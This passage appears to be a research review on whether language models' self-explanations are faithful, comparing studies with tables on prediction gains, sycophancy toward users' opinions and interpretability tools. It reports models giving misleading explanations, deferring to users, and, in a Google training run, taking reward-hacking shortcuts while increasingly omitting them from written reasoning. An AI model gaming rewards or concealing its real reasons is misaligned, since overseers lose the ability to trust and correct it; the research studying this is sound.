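*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered questions on seven subjects, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will quit. Five other models then predicted their answers to similar cases that differed in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models improved these predictions, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11% to 36.5%.

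The researchers tested whether the models had special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain in percent.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
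| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, but other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit. A model that knew only the question and the answer could therefore supply most of what made an explanation useful by drawing on a good general theory of why someone would give that answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. In one example, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have led it to go straight both times, so it couldn't have been the whole cause.

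### When explanations don't help

Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from models' ordinary explanations. They looked for unexpected behavior in realistic conversations, then changed parts of the prompt to find out what had caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 responses because it was misled by the names of two values, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

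They then asked two Qwen models to explain behavior of this kind and gave the explanations to five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations didn't help any of these models predict which changes to the prompt would affect the behavior. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on explanations based on experiments, the models' own explanations became specific and confident but were often wrong, and they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

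The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they asked about different kinds of behavior. A model that diagnoses heart disease is likely to rely on age and blood pressure, as a doctor would, so an ordinary explanation will often be right. Karvonen and colleagues selected behavior because it was unexpected, so ordinary explanations are more likely to fail. If so, models' explanations are least useful for unexpected behavior, which is what people most need explained.

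The predictors also had different information. Those in Karvonen and colleagues' test saw the whole conversation, while those in the positive study saw only a short question and answer. A predictor that already has good evidence gains less from an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations of yes-or-no answers raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15, and that they also helped people. But the difference in information can't fully explain the negative result, since the untrained Qwen models' explanations didn't help weak predictors either.

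Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's internal activity, but the tools didn't improve its score on Gemma's behavior. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 without them and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior. But when the researchers checked one tool, they found that its output described the cause as leading to the behavior for only 0.6% of the real causes.

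### The same cause, asked about in both directions

Karvonen and colleagues also asked about a single cause in both directions. They showed the models posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, followed by the user's opinion. The opinion had changed the model's verdict in half of the cases, and in the other half the model would have agreed with the user anyway.

The forward question was whether the verdict would change without the opinion, and the backward question was why the model had reached its verdict. The researchers trained separate copies of each model for the two questions, using other kinds of behavior. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model said "yes" to the forward question or named the opinion in answering the backward one.

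| Model | Forward, opinion mattered | Forward, it didn't | Backward, opinion mattered | Backward, it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 82 | 9 | 84 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, trained | 11 | 0 | 61 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 about Qwen3 8B | 67 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 about Qwen3.5 397B | 32 | 3 | 100 | 100 |

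A model that recognizes the real cause should usually say the user's opinion mattered when it did, and rarely when it didn't. The untrained models couldn't tell these cases apart, either when predicting the effect of removing the opinion or when explaining their verdicts. After training, Qwen3 8B could do so when predicting but not when explaining. In its explanations, it had learned to blame the opinion almost regardless of whether it had mattered.

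As an outside observer, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same difference. It could partly tell when the user's opinion had mattered, but it named that opinion every time someone asked why the model had agreed with the user. It seems to have relied on a general theory that assistants tend to agree with users.

The backward question isn't always harder, however. Qwen3.5 397B was correct in about 65% of its explanations and 56% of its predictions. Its predictions were less accurate because it rarely said that removing the opinion would make a difference. Besides their direction, the two questions differ in the answers they allow. An explanation can mention several influences, including one that only made the model more confident, while a prediction must be yes or no.

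### Unable to find the cause, or trained not to mention it

When a model doesn't name the real cause, it may be unable to find it, or it may have learned not to state it. Inability seems more likely in many of these cases. Qwen3 8B had no obvious reason to hide that it chose a show because of its place on the list, and neither did the models that couldn't name their own triggers. In the positive study, misleading explanations were also more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race or sex did. We would expect the opposite if the models were mainly hiding social bias.

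Training can also discourage a model from stating a cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

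*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. It was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

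The model had mentioned nearly 90% of its shortcuts at the start, so inability probably doesn't explain why it left some out at the end. It may have been hiding them deliberately, or it may have come, with practice, to take some shortcuts without reasoning about them in writing.

More practice at explaining could help a model that can't find the cause of its behavior, as it did with the reported weights. But training that rewards explanations that merely look good could also teach the model to leave out the real cause. Models' tendency to describe themselves favorably adds to this risk, since people may accept a flattering explanation more easily. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.
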